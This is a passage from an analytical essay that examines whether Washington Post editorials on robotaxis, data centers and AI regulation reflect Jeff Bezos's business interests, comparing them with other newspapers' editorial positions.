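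The editorial closest to AI regulation appeared on October 18, less than three weeks after Zoox announced that Washington would be its next market. Its headline called safety "a phony excuse" for delaying self-driving cars in the city. The dispute was over whether a government should finish studying an AI system before letting it operate. Washington required a human at the wheel during tests, and a bill to allow driverless service was stuck in a D.C. Council committee, according to Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* (2025). The committee's chairman, Charles Allen, was waiting for a safety study from the city's transportation department. "I'd rather get it done right than get it done fast," he told The 51st in *What's the deal with self-driving cars in D.C.?*

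The study had been due in October 2022. In *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?*, Masley also wanted the city to legalize the cars, and found that the department had published draft rules for testing permits in January 2022 but never finished them. So a writer outside the Post shared the board's impatience after looking at the same record. But Masley saw no strong evidence that officials were blocking the cars on purpose, which makes it hard to justify one Post editorial's accusation of "sabotage" by the department.

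A law allowing driverless taxis would probably have helped Zoox's rival Waymo before Zoox. Waymo had been testing in Washington since April 2024, while Zoox had only just started, The 51st reported.

### Self-driving cars before and after the memo

On January 30, 2025, while Shipley was still opinion editor, the board called for a national framework for self-driving cars, according to *Waymo's Big Week* (2025), in the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy. The board compared the 40,990 people killed on American roads in 2023 to a full baseball stadium. A post on a computer-security forum, *Your robot chauffeur is on its way. Welcome it* (hawki, 2025), copied the crash figures from what is almost certainly the same editorial. According to those figures, over 33 million miles Waymo's cars had 62 percent fewer crashes reported to police than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer that set off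 the air bags.

Joan Claybrook, who once ran the federal road safety agency, objected in a letter to the newspaper, *Don't let the robot drive yet*. She pointed out that the figures came from Waymo itself and that 33 million miles was tiny compared with the 3 trillion that Americans drove in 2023. She also complained that the board had not disclosed Bezos's stake in Zoox. The gaps in disclosure therefore began before the memo and before O'Neal.

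Claybrook's comparison of distances is less damaging than it sounds, because Waymo's cars had driven far enough to reveal a difference in common crashes, though not in deaths. In The Washington Post's *The long view of self-driving cars* (February 15, 2026), the board gave the human rate as roughly one death per 100 million miles and said Waymo had passed 127 million without causing a fatal crash. Human drivers would average about 1.3 deaths over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would still have about a 28 percent chance of causing none. The board had better evidence on serious injuries, which were about 90 percent lower in Waymo's data.

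In the February 2026 editorial, the board also disclosed that Bezos owned the Post and had founded Amazon, a competitor of Waymo. The board held that politicians were the main obstacle whether or not it made this disclosure.

An editorial from June 2022 looks more cautious. The board warned about cars that "don't drive themselves but manage to convince the drivers that they do" and mildly criticized Tesla for calling its driver-assistance system Autopilot, according to The Truth About Cars' *The Washington Post Catches Up to the Perils of Self-Driving* (2022). But the board distinguished those cars from fully driverless ones, so it did not contradict itself in 2025. One reader commented at the time that a newspaper owned by Bezos was attacking a technology best known from Elon Musk's cars. People have thus connected both a warning and an endorsement to Bezos's business interests.

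The memo and O'Neal are poor explanations for the board's support of self-driving cars, which predates both. The January editorial is also the closest the board is known to have come, before the memo, to requesting federal rules on an AI product. It is unclear how strict the board wanted those rules to be, and Claybrook dismissed an industry group's "policy framework" as weak.

### Six months of opinion on data centers

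Data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, matter far more to Amazon than driverless taxis do. In June 2026 Amazon was spending about $60 billion on new sites in four states, and its cloud business earns much higher margins than its retail business. That month Paul Farhi, who reported for the Post for 35 years, reviewed the opinion section's treatment of data centers for Washingtonian. He looked at editorials, guest op-eds, a podcast and letters, and could not find one editorial or opinion column from the previous six months that opposed building them.

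The section disclosed Bezos's interest only some of the time. The board did not disclose it on June 8, when it attacked "finger-in-the-wind" politicians who opposed new construction. The newsroom had disclosed it a day earlier, in a front-page story about residents fighting an Amazon data center in Ohio.

The Post has its own financial reason to favor AI companies. OpenAI pays it to show its articles and links in ChatGPT under a deal announced in 2025, and has also committed to spend $138 billion on Amazon's cloud service. Farhi found hardly any mention of the content deal in Post opinion pieces about AI, even those about ChatGPT. The content deal would create a conflict of interest under any owner. It may also have made the copyright question from the board's December 2023 editorial less urgent for the newspaper, because OpenAI was now paying to use its articles.

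A Post spokesperson, Olivia Petersen, would not discuss particular articles but told Farhi that the Post aims to make Bezos's ownership clear in editorials that mention him or Amazon "in a meaningful way." Under that policy, the board can defend data centers without a disclosure if it does not mention Amazon.

Farhi and Folkenflik both showed that editorials agreed with Bezos's interests and that the Post often failed to tell readers so. Neither produced evidence that Bezos had dictated an editorial. They also did not count the editorials that went against his interests, so their work does not show how unusual the agreement was. Bezos has money in retail, cloud computing, rockets, energy and AI, so a board that likes quick construction and light rules will often agree with his interests without any instruction.

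### What Bezos and Amazon want from AI law

Bezos told CNBC (2026) in May that he spent his time at Amazon and Prometheus, a company he helps run that builds AI tools for engineers, on AI. He expected AI to make food and housing cheaper if governments did not "hamstring it with regulation too early". He also reaffirmed the opinion section's two pillars.

Bezos accepts some regulation of AI. On June 11 he said that the government had a legitimate role, citing the federal aviation and drug regulators, and that rules should deal with how people use AI, according to TechNews' *貝佐斯肯定政府監管 AI 有必要合理性，但不是從此不蓋資料中心這麼簡單* (2026). He rejected a ban on data centers in the same interview, three days after the board's June 8 editorial. His view that rules should deal with use would make him skeptical of a law like SB 1047, which put duties on the developers of models, but it leaves room for rules on AI in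 hiring or medicine.

Amazon's position on preemption is less clear. In 2025 the trade group Incompas lobbied for the ten-year moratorium on behalf of members including Amazon, AppleInsider reported. In its own submission to the federal government, Amazon complained about a "growing patchwork" of rules but did not ask for preemption, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. TechNet, another group to which Amazon belongs, wanted state laws on developing the most advanced models paused until national standards were in place.

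An editorial supporting either kind of pause would therefore have suited some group that represents Amazon. Even so, the opinion section published Brennen and Sanderson's guest op-ed opposing the moratorium.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The best evidence of an instruction from Bezos would be a message about a particular AI editorial, a draft changed at his request, or an account from a board member. Such accounts came out quickly after he blocked the Harris endorsement, but none is known for an editorial on AI. Editors who know what Bezos sells may still avoid offending him without being asked, which would leave no record.

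A sudden reversal that served Amazon and broke with the free-market creed would also suggest Bezos's influence. State tax breaks for data centers look like a good test, because they help Amazon and a strict free-marketeer should dislike them. But an editorial against the tax breaks could still please Bezos despite his interest in Amazon, because he told CNBC that there was "way too much corporate welfare".

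If new staff caused a change, the board's position should have changed when people joined or left. O'Neal's earlier editorials at the Wall Street Journal might show whether he brought his views with him, and columns by departed board members might show the old board's views. On data centers, the old and new staff overlap. The deputy opinion editor, whom Washingtonian names as Hohmann, stayed on from Shipley's board and took part in a May 2026 podcast called "Why data centers don't deserve so much hate".

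Bezos had a part in replacing the staff. An owner who picks an editor for that editor's opinions has less need to dictate editorials. If the new staff changed the board's position, Bezos would still bear some responsibility, because he would have used his power over hiring.

The third possibility is that the board applied the same principles to a new question. The Biden order was mainly about federal reporting, while the moratorium was about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI at all. If this explains a change, the board's reasons in 2025 should fit what it had written earlier, and other newspapers should have moved in the same direction around the same time.

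### What other editorial boards wrote

Newspapers that did not go through an overhaul like the Post's disagreed with one another about state AI laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* backed SB 1047 in August 2024. The paper's board preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws but did not trust Congress to write them. It hoped a California law would push Congress to set standards that might later replace the state law.

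The Financial Times also preferred federal rules. The source here for its editorial is the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024), which quotes its preference for having safety rules "enacted at a federal level". The letter replied that states could not wait for Congress, an argument much like the Los Angeles Times'. Both boards wanted federal rules in principle, so the dispute was about what to do in the meantime.

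In June 2025, the Seattle Times editorial *US Senate should strike AI regulation ban from budget bill* opposed the moratorium for local reasons. Washington State had passed laws on altered campaign ads, fabricated sexual images of minors and forged likenesses, and it stood to lose access to $1.2 billion in broadband money if it kept enforcing its AI rules.

Bloomberg's board took the other side in December 2025, a week before Trump signed his order on state laws. Its editorial *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025) asked whether it was wise to put "50 different US statehouses" in charge, after state lawmakers introduced some 600 AI bills in 2024. In May 2026, the board's *Data Centers Aren’t the Enemy* (2026) called a national moratorium on data centers a "historic mistake". The version reprinted by the Miami Herald (2026) included the condition that companies should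 pay for the infrastructure upgrades their data centers require.

A board could therefore arrive at these views without Bezos's memo or O'Neal, which weakens any claim that the Post needed its overhaul to defend data centers, or would have needed it to support a single national rulebook. But this does not show that events changed anyone's mind. No Bloomberg editorial on SB 1047 has been found, and Bloomberg's board may have wanted a single rulebook all along. The overhaul could have brought the Post to a position that Bloomberg already held.

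The growth of data centers also did not lead every editorial board to the same position. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania’s data center boom needs a pause* (2026) noted that nearly three-quarters of the state's voters opposed having a data center in their community, with more than 50 planned or under construction. If local opposition moved editorial boards, the Post's board might also have been expected to hesitate, since one of the country's densest groups of data centers is in Northern Virginia, a few miles from its office.
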